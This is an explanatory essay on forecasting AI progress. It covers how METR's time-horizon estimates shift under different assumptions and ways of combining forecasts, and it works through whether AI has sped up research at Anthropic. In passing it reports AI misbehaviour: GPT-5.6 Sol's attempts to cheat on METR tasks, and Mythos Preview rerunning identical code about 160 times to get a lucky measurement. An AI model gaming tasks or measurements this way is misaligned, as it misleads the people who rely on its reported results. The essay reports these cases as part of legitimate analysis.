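Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has published changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. The public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems in which the model has to optimise something. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of these five and from 25% to 100% on another.

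This fall doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that it had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation problems. Removing the public tasks therefore removes any benefit from leaked tasks, but it also gives less weight to optimisation, which the model is good at. METR would need new private optimisation tasks to separate the two effects.

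The last major change concerns the human task times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably too long, just as the top scorers in an exam were probably a little lucky, so noise can inflate the strongest models' 50% horizons.

METR can't remove the noise, so it used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more noise and measures the effect. METR made 200 noisier copies of the data at each of several noise levels, recalculated the horizons and fitted the relationship

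horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(cλ),

where λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already in the data. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate without noise. For Opus 4.6 that estimate is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original. It implies that doubling the noise lengthens the horizon by about 57% on average, and METR assumes that removing the noise would shorten it by the same factor. But in METR's simulations, doubling the noise had effects ranging from none to a rise of 150%, so the true correction could be anywhere between zero and 60%.

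METR also tried a simpler check, counting every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%, and some were still above eight hours. A few badly overestimated long tasks therefore can't explain the whole result.

### Changing several together

Changing one assumption at a time can mislead when two assumptions affect the same part of a calculation. Giving every model the same β lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by about 30%, and correcting for noise lowers it by 36%. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would leave a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes. METR got 7 hours 51 minutes with both changes, close to the result of the noise correction alone. The two changes seem to correct much the same problem, so an analyst who added their effects would count the same correction twice.

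A joint sensitivity analysis avoids this by recalculating the result for combinations of assumptions. METR combined the noise correction with several curves, first for all tasks and then for private tasks only.

| Curve, after noise correction | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Same β for every model | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
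| Weibull curve, from survival analysis | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

With the noise correction, the choice of curve changes the horizon by about an hour on all tasks and by less than half an hour on private tasks alone. Dropping the public tasks lowers the horizon by one and a half to two and a half hours, whichever curve METR uses. Two analysts who both accept the correction should therefore debate which tasks to include rather than which curve to use.

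### Dividing up a difference

Suppose one analyst accepts METR's standard estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6, while another drops the public tasks, corrects for noise, and gets 5 hours 20 minutes. They want to know which change accounts for more of the difference.

The answer depends on which change they make first. If they drop the public tasks first, the horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, and that step accounts for 72% of the total fall of 6 hours 39 minutes. If they correct for noise first, the horizon falls to 7 hours 38 minutes, and dropping the public tasks then accounts for only 35%. Each analyst could truthfully present either change as the more important one.

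Measuring in hours also makes the later change look smaller, because the same percentage of a shorter horizon is fewer hours. Since horizons grow by doubling, the analysts should measure the changes in doublings. For example, dropping the public tasks first shortens the horizon by log₂(11 h 59 min / 7 h 11 min), or 0.74 doublings.

| Size of the fall, in doublings | Public tasks dropped first | Noise corrected first | Average |
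|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping public tasks | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Correcting for noise | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Total | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The order still matters because the two changes interact. The noise correction lowers the horizon by 36% when METR uses all its tasks but by 26% when it uses only the private ones. This may be because some of the public tasks are long, and errors in the human times for long tasks most affect a strong model's horizon.

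Averaging over both orders attributes 54% of the fall to dropping the public tasks and 46% to correcting the noise. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The shares add up to the whole difference and don't depend on which change is made first. Three assumptions can be changed in six orders, and averaging over them requires eight results, one for each combination of assumptions, while ten assumptions would require 1,024.

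The average is a fair way to divide the difference when there is no reason to prefer either order. But if both analysts already agree that leaked tasks make the public results unusable, they should drop those tasks first and ask only how much the noise correction adds. The shares also can't be more reliable than the results they come from, and the noise correction is very uncertain. Neither assumption explains most of the difference here, so the analysts would have to resolve both.

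### Errors in level and errors in slope

A gap of 1.17 doublings takes about 104 days to close if the doubling time is 89 days, and about 153 days if it is 131. So if the two analysts agree on the doubling time, their dates for any future horizon will be about 3.5 to 5 months apart, whether that horizon is one month or a thousand years.

A disagreement about the doubling time has a different effect. The table compares forecasts that start from a 12-hour horizon with doubling times of 89 and 131 days, counting a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

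| Horizon needed | Gap from the starting horizon (12 h or 5 h 20 min) | Gap from the doubling time (89 or 131 days) |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 3.5–5 months | 5 months |
| One year of work | 3.5–5 months | 10 months |
| Ten years of work | 3.5–5 months | 15 months |
| A thousand years of work | 3.5–5 months | 24 months |

An error in the estimated level of current capability moves every forecast date by the same few months, while an error in the slope of the trend moves later dates more. An error about how the slope will change can move dates even further. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing that assumption alone can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A disagreement about Opus 4.6's exact time horizon could not explain a twenty-year gap between two AGI dates.

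METR planned its original study with this in mind. In its note on the limits of the measure, METR explains that it hardly matters whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds, because the slope of the trend would be much the same. The study's main results were that the horizon doubled every six to seven months and, if that continued, would reach one month of work in 2030.

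But an error in level that affects only recent models also changes the slope. The corrections above mostly affect recent models. For earlier models, dropping the public tasks usually changes little, and before Opus 4.5 the noise correction made no substantial difference to 50% horizons. A doubling time of 89 days gives 8.2 doublings in two years. If the last model's horizon is 1.17 doublings too high and the first model's is right, the corrected line between the two should have a doubling time of about 104 days. A line fitted to a dozen models would change less if only the last one was wrong. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a similar concern that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks could give a false picture of how much progress sped up in 2025.

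### What sensitivity analysis misses

Sensitivity analysis covers only the assumptions that someone thought to change. METR's note recalculated the horizon with many different curves, but always measured a task's difficulty for AI by how long the task takes people. In March, METR listed dropping this measure among several changes that it considered reasonable but couldn't make for the note. Fithian dropped it in October, and his horizons predicted the models' results better than those from METR's method.

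Independent evidence gives some reason to doubt that assumption. The price of a freelance programming task should roughly reflect how long it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between the price of these tasks and how often a model succeeded at them, and METR doesn't know why.

Refitting METR's data can't test some other assumptions, because every calculation uses the same tasks. Witkin points out, using METR's own list of shortcomings, that none of the tasks involve working with or against other agents and that very few penalize mistakes. To learn what happens when mistakes have serious consequences, METR would need different tasks, and the results could be very different. For example, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

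The analyst also chooses which assumptions to change, and that choice can decide the direction of the result. Most of the changes in METR's March note lower the 50% horizons of recent models, but METR could have chosen others that raise them. When several people complete the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, and an ordinary average would be about 25% longer. METR also ignores people who gave up, and counting their attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would lengthen the task times further. Timing top engineers from AI companies would shorten them. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon also depends heavily on how METR scores the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026).

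Four defensible changes could therefore all lower a horizon or all raise it, depending on whether a critic or an enthusiast chose them. Counting how many variants agree doesn't help. METR's note includes about ten alternative curves but only one test without public tasks, so a majority would mostly reflect the criticism that was easiest to program.

Two people who disagree can limit this freedom by writing the list of changes together before either sees the results. Each should name the assumptions they distrust in the other's estimate, and at least one that could move their own estimate in a direction that weakens their case. They should then publish every combination they calculate, including those that make no difference.

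## Choosing one estimate or combining several

An analyst can sometimes test the assumption on which two estimates differ and drop the estimate that fails the test. More often, someone needs a number before a test is possible, so the analyst has to choose one estimate or combine them.

The further ahead we extrapolate a trend, the more the result depends on the assumed shape of the curve. For forecasts beyond a year or so, an estimate based on causes is therefore usually the better choice.

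A trend can also fail within months if its cause, such as the scaling up of reinforcement learning, reaches a limit. The analyst should therefore ask how much further that cause can go.

Having more data is a reason to rely on the trend only if the older results came from similar conditions. METR's six-model trend of March 2025, for example, predicted later results more accurately than the full record did.

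A forecaster's good record may be weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, describes a comparison of 12 American economic forecasting services in which those that ranked higher in 1971 tended to rank lower in 1972. Records are more useful when they cover many similar cases. Armstrong's review of 14 studies, for example, found that judgement predicts companies' annual earnings better than extrapolation does. No panel has a comparable record on AI. Armstrong also concludes that expertise helps people assess current conditions more than it helps them predict change. This is a reason to ask AI researchers what models can do now, even if their predicted dates for AGI deserve little weight.

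CeSIA advises that departing from recent patterns requires strong evidence. The best evidence is of a change that directly affects the quantity being forecast, by an amount the analyst can estimate. If a company cancelled its next large training run, for example, a projection based on that run going ahead would be wrong, however accurate the trend had been. A general argument that AI will soon speed up its own development is much weaker evidence until someone measures the effect.

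### Starting from similar cases

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued for starting forecasts from past cases. They wrote that people treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman called this approach the inside view. It relies on plans and scenarios, and its forecasts tend to be too optimistic. The outside view ignores the details of the problem and uses the results of a reference class of similar cases.

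In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman illustrates the difference with a school textbook that he and some colleagues were writing in the 1970s. After a year of work, each team member privately estimated how long the rest would take, and the answers centred on two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast based on similar teams a fluke. He argues that a base rate gives a rough starting point, which the forecaster can adjust for what is special about the case.

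The team had based its two-year estimate partly on its progress through the chapters it had already written, which were easier than the rest. Extrapolating from a project's own progress can therefore be an inside view, even though it uses only past results. For an AI trend, taking the outside view would mean checking how often similar trends in technology lasted as long as the forecast assumes this one will. People now use "outside view" so loosely that a 2021 post by Kokotajlo, listed in the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, is titled *Taboo "Outside View"*.

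Critics reply that choosing the reference class requires judgement. Kahneman concedes this by limiting his claim to properly chosen classes. For METR's horizons, choosing a window means deciding which past doublings count as similar, and that choice moves the forecast for February 2027 from 44 hours to 206 hours. The choice matters even more for catastrophic risk.

CeSIA's own example shows how loose the comparison can get. To estimate how long AI takes to go from safe to potentially dangerous, the textbook suggests looking at language models' progress towards multi-step deception, the move from peaceful to military nuclear technology, and the spread of the gene-editing method CRISPR. It says these cases might point to two to five years. But the atomic bomb came before nuclear power stations, so the nuclear case hardly fits a pattern of safe technology becoming dangerous.

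Reference classes are still useful despite this objection, because a forecast built from a plan involves more judgements, and they are harder to see. An analyst can name several defensible classes before calculating anything, then compare the results. Results that roughly agree make a good starting point, but if they differ as much as METR's windows do, the analyst still has to argue about causes. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommends reference classes in addition to traditional methods in construction planning, which amounts to using both kinds of estimate.

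### Averaging two forecasts

In their 1969 paper *The Combination of Forecasts*, the econometricians J. M. Bates and Clive Granger argued against the usual practice of trying to pick the better of two forecasts and discarding the other, because the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either.

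Combining helps most when the forecasts come from different methods. Armstrong describes a study of quarterly earnings forecasts for 96 firms. Averaging two judgemental forecasts reduced the typical error by 0.6%, averaging two extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%, and averaging one of each reduced it by 5.2%. Across 30 comparisons in many fields, equally weighted averages reduced errors by 12.5%. These reductions are measured against the average error of the separate forecasts, so they don't mean that combining usually beats the best one.

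Bates and Granger's method starts by checking each set of forecasts for bias and correcting any, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains. It then chooses the weights that make the combined error as small as possible. For two forecasts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the weight on the first is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If the errors are uncorrelated, each forecast's weight is proportional to its precision, 1/σ².

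Here is an invented example. A trend gives a 50% time horizon of 83 hours for February 2027, with a standard deviation of a factor of 2. A panel gives 30 hours, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. In logarithms, the trend's standard deviation is 1 doubling, so its precision is 1. The panel's is log₂ 3, or 1.58 doublings, so its precision is 0.40. The trend therefore gets 1/1.40, or about 72% of the weight, and the combined forecast is

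83^0.72 × 30^0.28 ≈ 62 hours,

with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.8.

The errors probably aren't independent, because the panel's members have seen METR's chart too. The table shows the effect of correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on trend | Weight on panel | Combined forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 28% | 62 hours | factor of 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 11% | 74 hours | factor of 2.0 |
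| 0.8 | 127% | −27% | 110 hours | factor of 1.9 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the combined forecast is hardly more certain than the trend alone. With a correlation of 0.8, the panel's weight is negative and the combined forecast is higher than both originals, because the formula treats the panel as a noisier version of the trend that exaggerates the same errors. A panel forecast below the trend is then a sign that both are too low. The mathematics is valid, but few people should rely on this result unless they know the correlation very well.

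### Why equal weights do so well

Simple averages of forecasts often do at least as well as combinations with fitted weights, although in theory fitted weights should do better. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research on combining forecasts. In one competition with 100,000 data series, a plain average of several methods came third for yearly data.

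The most common explanation is that the weights are inaccurate. An analyst has to estimate each forecast's accuracy from a limited number of past errors, and mistakes in those estimates can reduce the combined forecast's accuracy by more than the ideal weights would improve it. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports this explanation with simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier study.

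The invented example shows how this happens, because fitted weights can lose more accuracy relative to equal weights than they can gain. With equal weights and uncorrelated errors, the combined forecast is 50 hours with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.9, only slightly worse than the 1.8 from precision weighting. But if the analyst has the two accuracies backwards and the panel is the better forecaster, the 72% weight on the trend gives a factor of 2.25, while equal weights still give 1.9.

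Breaks in a trend add to the problem, because weights fitted before a break may be wrong after it. Wang and colleagues recommend simple averages when historical data are scarce or conditions change, and both are true of AI. LEAP's scored questions contain about as much information as one or two independent questions, which is far too little to estimate a panel's accuracy.

Equal weights aren't always the most accurate, however. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in a paper also called *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of fitting weights, and two were more accurate than the simple average. Armstrong cites a study of rainfall and river flow in 11 regions where equal weights reduced errors by 9.4% and weights based on past accuracy reduced them by 14.6%. AI forecasters lack the long records of a fairly stable process that hydrologists have.

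Armstrong recommends equal weights unless there is strong evidence for unequal ones, and suggests averaging the fitted weights with equal weights if there is some evidence. Averaging them in the example gives the trend 61% of the weight and produces a forecast of 56 hours. Smith and Wallis's results also support ignoring correlations when setting weights, but the analyst should still include the correlation when calculating the interval. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the standard deviation of the 62-hour forecast from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 2.0.

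### Keeping both possibilities

Averaging works when both forecasts are noisy estimates of the same thing. Bates and Granger warned that if two forecasts make different assumptions about how the variables are related, combining them may not improve on the better one. Many disputes about AI involve forecasts that differ in this way.

The forecasts from METR's 2019 and 2024 windows are 44 hours and 206 hours. This example assumes that the higher forecast is right if the causes of the recent speed-up persist, that the lower one is right if they fade, and that new models land around the correct trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. Precision weighting would give 95 hours, with a 95% interval from 59 to 154 hours. That interval excludes both forecasts, and if each is equally likely to be right, the result has only about a 20% chance of falling inside it.

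Todd's forecasts between the old and new trends had the same weakness. A halfway forecast limits the largest possible error, so it can be a sensible single number, but it poorly describes what will probably happen.

A mixture, also called a linear pool, avoids this problem by keeping both distributions:

P(horizon ≤ x) = p × P₁(horizon ≤ x) + (1 − p) × P₂(horizon ≤ x).

Here p is the probability that the first estimate's assumption is true, which doesn't depend on how precise that estimate is. With p at 50%, the 95% interval runs from about 25 to 364 hours, with most of the probability near 44 and 206. CeSIA's textbook also recommends mixtures, but its example is misleading. One method gives three to four years, another gives one and a half to two, and the textbook suggests that a combined model might predict two to three. A mixture would put most of its probability below and above that range.

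A rough check can show whether two estimates conflict. The analyst divides the gap between them by √(σ₁² + σ₂²), the standard deviation expected for the gap if both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent. The invented forecasts of 83 and 30 hours are 0.8 standard deviations apart, so both could be reasonable estimates of the same quantity. The two window forecasts are 3.2 standard deviations apart, so at least one probably rests on a false assumption. But wide intervals can hide a conflict. If the analyst knows that the estimates rest on incompatible assumptions, a mixture is better even when they pass the check.

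For the invented pair, the choice mainly affects the spread. Precision weighting gives an 80% interval from 29 to 132 hours, while a mixture with equal probabilities gives 12 to 173. Wang and colleagues give the mixture's variance as

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²,

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of each forecast, wᵢ is its weight, and μ is the mean of the mixture. The second sum measures disagreement. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) notes that either the first sum or the total can be called the uncertainty of a survey, so an analyst should check which one a panel reports. Pooling can also change a forecast's shape. Two forecasters may both think a surprise is more likely on the high side, yet their pooled forecast can lean towards the low side because they disagree about the middle.

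*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that a mixture of forecasts produces intervals that are too wide if every forecaster's intervals are already accurate. The extra width helps when the original intervals are too narrow, which is likely for AI because published intervals usually leave out model uncertainty.

New results should change the mixture's weights. In Bayesian model averaging, the analyst multiplies each model's earlier probability by the probability it gave to the observed result, then rescales the products so they add up to one. As a rough example, METR's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 4 hours for Mythos Preview about two months later. For the later date, the slow trend predicted about 87 minutes and the fast trend about 112. If results typically scatter around each trend by half a doubling,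 the Mythos Preview result favours the fast trend by nearly 7 to 1, which would raise that trend's probability from 50% to 87%.

But the 4-hour result is far above both predictions. A scatter of a whole doubling fits it better, and with that scatter the fast trend's probability rises only to 62%. Wang and colleagues point out that the method assumes one of the models is true, so its weights can converge on a single model even when all of them are wrong. The analyst should therefore keep some probability for a case that neither estimate describes.

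### When one error costs more

The middle of a distribution isn't always the best number to plan for. Suppose a company must decide now how strong its security should be in February 2027, and underestimating AI's time horizon would cost it four times as much per hour of error as overestimating would. Raising the planned figure slightly helps if the true horizon turns out higher and hurts if it turns out lower. The company should keep raising it until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

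4 × P(horizon > x) = 1 × P(horizon < x).

This is true when P(horizon < x) is 4/5, so the company should plan for the 80th percentile. If the costs are proportional to the error in doublings instead of hours, the percentile is the same.

| Estimate, from the invented example | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 30 hours | 76 hours |
| Precision weighting, uncorrelated errors | 62 hours | 102 hours |
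| Mixture with equal probabilities | 56 hours | 120 hours |
| Precision weighting, correlation of 0.5 | 74 hours | 132 hours |
| Trend alone | 83 hours | 149 hours |

The mixture has a lower median than either weighted average but a higher 80th percentile than the uncorrelated average. The choice between the mixture and the uncorrelated average matters more when underestimating is much worse than overestimating, because the company should then plan for a higher percentile, where the gap between them is wider. If underestimating is 99 times as bad as overestimating, the company should plan for the 99th percentile, which is about 240 hours with uncorrelated precision weighting and 400 with the mixture.

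The cost ratio is usually a guess. In the uncorrelated example, ratios between 2 and 10 give planning figures from 80 to 136 hours, so the choice of ratio matters about as much as the choice of method. The rule also assumes that costs rise in proportion to the error. If a disaster happens only above some threshold, the rule doesn't apply, and the company needs the probability of crossing that threshold.

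When errors in one direction would do more harm than errors in the other, the analyst should adjust for this only once. Armstrong cites a survey of sales forecasters in which 70.4% preferred to forecast too low and only 14.6% too high. If panel members have already raised their estimates to be safe, moving to the 80th percentile adds a second safety margin. The analyst should ask them for their honest medians and ranges, publish the combined estimate without adjustment, and show the planning figure separately.

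### How climate scientists combined their estimates

Climate scientists resolved a similar disagreement over equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Estimates from warming since the 19th century tended to be lower than those from climate models. In 1979 a panel led by Jule Charney estimated the sensitivity at between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and in 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave that range.

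The simplest estimates of climate sensitivity from past warming used an energy balance. They divided the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide by the additional energy that Earth sends to space per degree of warming. The IPCC's sixth assessment puts the extra heating at 3.93 watts per square metre. For illustration, if Earth sends out an additional 1.9 watts per square metre for each degree, the sensitivity is 2.1°C, and if it sends out 1.3, the sensitivity is 3.0°C. Researchers measured this energy loss per degree from past warming and assumed that it would stay constant.

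That assumption explained much of the gap. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2024) describes how the climate's response depends on where the sea warms. Over the past century, the western tropical Pacific warmed more than the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean. Warming in the west helps Earth shed heat, while warming in the east reduces the low clouds that reflect sunlight. Scientists expect the east to catch up eventually, which would make the climate more sensitive than the historical record suggests.

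Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined the historical record with evidence from the distant past and from the physical processes that amplify or dampen warming. They used one definition of sensitivity for all three, so that differences in definition couldn't look like disagreements. Because they had used climate models to interpret all three, they also looked for errors that could affect several lines of evidence at once. They then tested how dropping a whole line would change the result. The IPCC's chapter on the subject, by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), drew on similar evidence. The table shows the results, with a later update by Cooper and colleagues.

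| Assessment | Central estimate | About 66% range | About 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1°C | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| IPCC sixth assessment, 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2024 | 2.9°C | 2.4–3.5°C | 2.1–4.1°C |

Under Sherwood and colleagues' alternative assumptions, the 66% range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C.

Scientists had reasons not to rely on climate models alone. The newest generation gives sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6°C, according to *A fluctuation-dissipation theorem perspective on radiative responses to temperature perturbations* (2024), and the IPCC found that some of the most sensitive models match recent warming less well. Most models also fail to reproduce the observed cooling in the eastern Pacific, whose cause is still disputed, according to *The Antarctic ozone hole and the pattern effect on climate sensitivity*.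 Past warming gave good evidence against very low sensitivities but couldn't rule out high ones, so the scientists used it mainly as a lower limit. METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview should also be treated as a lower limit, because averaging it as though it were a central estimate would bias the result downwards.

The parallel with AI fails in several ways. Climate sensitivity is a fairly stable physical quantity, and conservation of energy constrains every estimate of it. No comparable law constrains estimates of AI progress, and companies can change its pace by spending more or less, or by reacting to forecasts. Climate scientists could also check their estimates against the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, but there is no earlier episode of machines automating research to check AI forecasts against. The evidence about AI also overlaps more, since panels read METR's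 charts and the AI Futures Project's model uses METR's horizons. Agreement among these sources should therefore narrow the range much less than agreement between ice-age evidence and cloud physics did.

The climate case also doesn't show which kind of AI estimate is too low. Estimates based on past warming were too low because of a specific physical effect, and an analyst who thinks an AI trend is also too low has to identify the cause. Climate scientists took about forty years to narrow Charney's range, while a forecast of AI's time horizon for next February will be out of date in March.

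## A worked case: has AI sped up AI research at Anthropic?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company fears a feedback loop in which AI models help build better models, which then help even more. Such a loop could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic, METR and outside commentators disagree about whether the company has already crossed the threshold.

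### What counts as crossing

Version 3.1 of the policy, which Anthropic applied in April 2026, gives two ways to cross the threshold. AI could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, or it could automate research and so dramatically speed up AI progress, for example to double the previous pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the second condition as making roughly two years of progress in one.

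The dispute is about the second condition. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Only acceleration that AI causes counts towards the threshold. A company can also speed up by hiring people or buying computing power, but neither is a sign of a feedback loop. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't be enough to reach the threshold. Anthropic expects that, with everything else constant, doubling the pace of progress would take far more than that, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

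An analyst therefore needs to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models now improve and how much of the difference AI caused. Anthropic starts with the first estimate, arguing that AI can't be speeding up progress if its models aren't improving faster than before. That doesn't quite follow, because if research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, AI could be doing a lot of the work needed to keep the pace constant. But this objection matters less once the pace has clearly risen.

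### The slopes

Anthropic uses the AECI, its internal capabilities index, to measure how fast its models improve. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic combined scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. It then kept only the Anthropic models that set a new company record, and divided the slope of their scores over time after a breakpoint by the slope before it. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios.

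| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model, so its score alone determines the new slope. A slope of 67.4 points a year implies a rise of about 11 points in the 61 days between the two releases. The post's author estimated from Anthropic's chart that the rise was only about 8 points, which would make the ratio about 3. The score is also uncertain, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview.

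Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. The trend still bent upwards at Mythos Preview, but the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and the method.

Later estimates support the lower ratio. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi writes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) The Haiku 5.5 card gave 1.7 times, and METR's figure in November was 1.9. If progress had continued at 67.4 points a year after April, these estimates should have been much higher.

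The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models behind METR's 1.9, which finished training between July and October. Zvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. That explanation is hard to maintain with the unreleased models included, but outsiders can't check those models' scores.

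The estimate also depends on the choice of analysis. METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but its estimates under other reasonable methods ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got only 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first explanation would suggest that the true acceleration is closer to 1.4, while the second would be a reason to keep 1.9. As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors.

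All these ratios measure how much faster the models' scores rose. None of them identifies the cause.

### What the staff report

In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

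According to Infobae, METR gave the polls very little weight because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. METR also had evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower with it.

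Their estimates were therefore too optimistic by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce 12 times to 8, which is still a very large gain. But an analyst can't simply apply this correction, because the trial used early-2025 tools on projects the developers already knew well, and an error in judging a small effect may be very different from an error in judging a large one.

In METR's follow-up, many developers were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so the follow-up probably underestimated the benefit. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and this kind of trial will get harder to run.

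Soon after employees began using Mythos Preview, some claimed that it had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it investigated only positive claims, so it could find exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

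Some of the model's failures would be strange for a human researcher. After finishing one optimisation task, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 employees, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, although four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the tools around it.

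In a more favourable outside test, evaluators gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. The model rediscovered four of the solution's five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The evaluators estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. However, the problem had a clear goal and quick feedback, which a lot of AI research lacks.

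Anthropic's automated tests no longer helped, because its recent models had passed nearly all of them. In April, it concluded that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, mainly because the executive responsible for the policy had judged so from how employees were using the model. Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. This is good evidence on the first condition but weaker evidence on the second, because AI can speed up a research team even if it can't replace anyone on it. Anthropic thought that AI which couldn't replace researchers was unlikely to produce a dramatic acceleration, since so much talent and computing power already goes into improving its models.

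### From faster work to faster research

People's answers to a question about productivity depend on what they think it covers. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a strict interpretation. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI assistance if every technical employee worked four times as fast, in meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely, but would expect powerful AI much sooner if it became convinced that the gain was real.

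Anthropic's staff may have been thinking mainly of the tasks they do with AI. Suppose that coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job becomes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times faster. Even with instant coding, the job would be only twice as fast.

The same calculation applies to the eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. If all that code were as useful as before, and coding had taken half of each engineer's time, the job as a whole would be about 1.8 times faster. The speedup would be smaller if some of the extra code was unnecessary, or if people now spend longer reviewing it. But researchers can spend the time they save on more coding. They might run analyses that used to take too long to be worthwhile, so the old division of time doesn't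 strictly limit the speedup.

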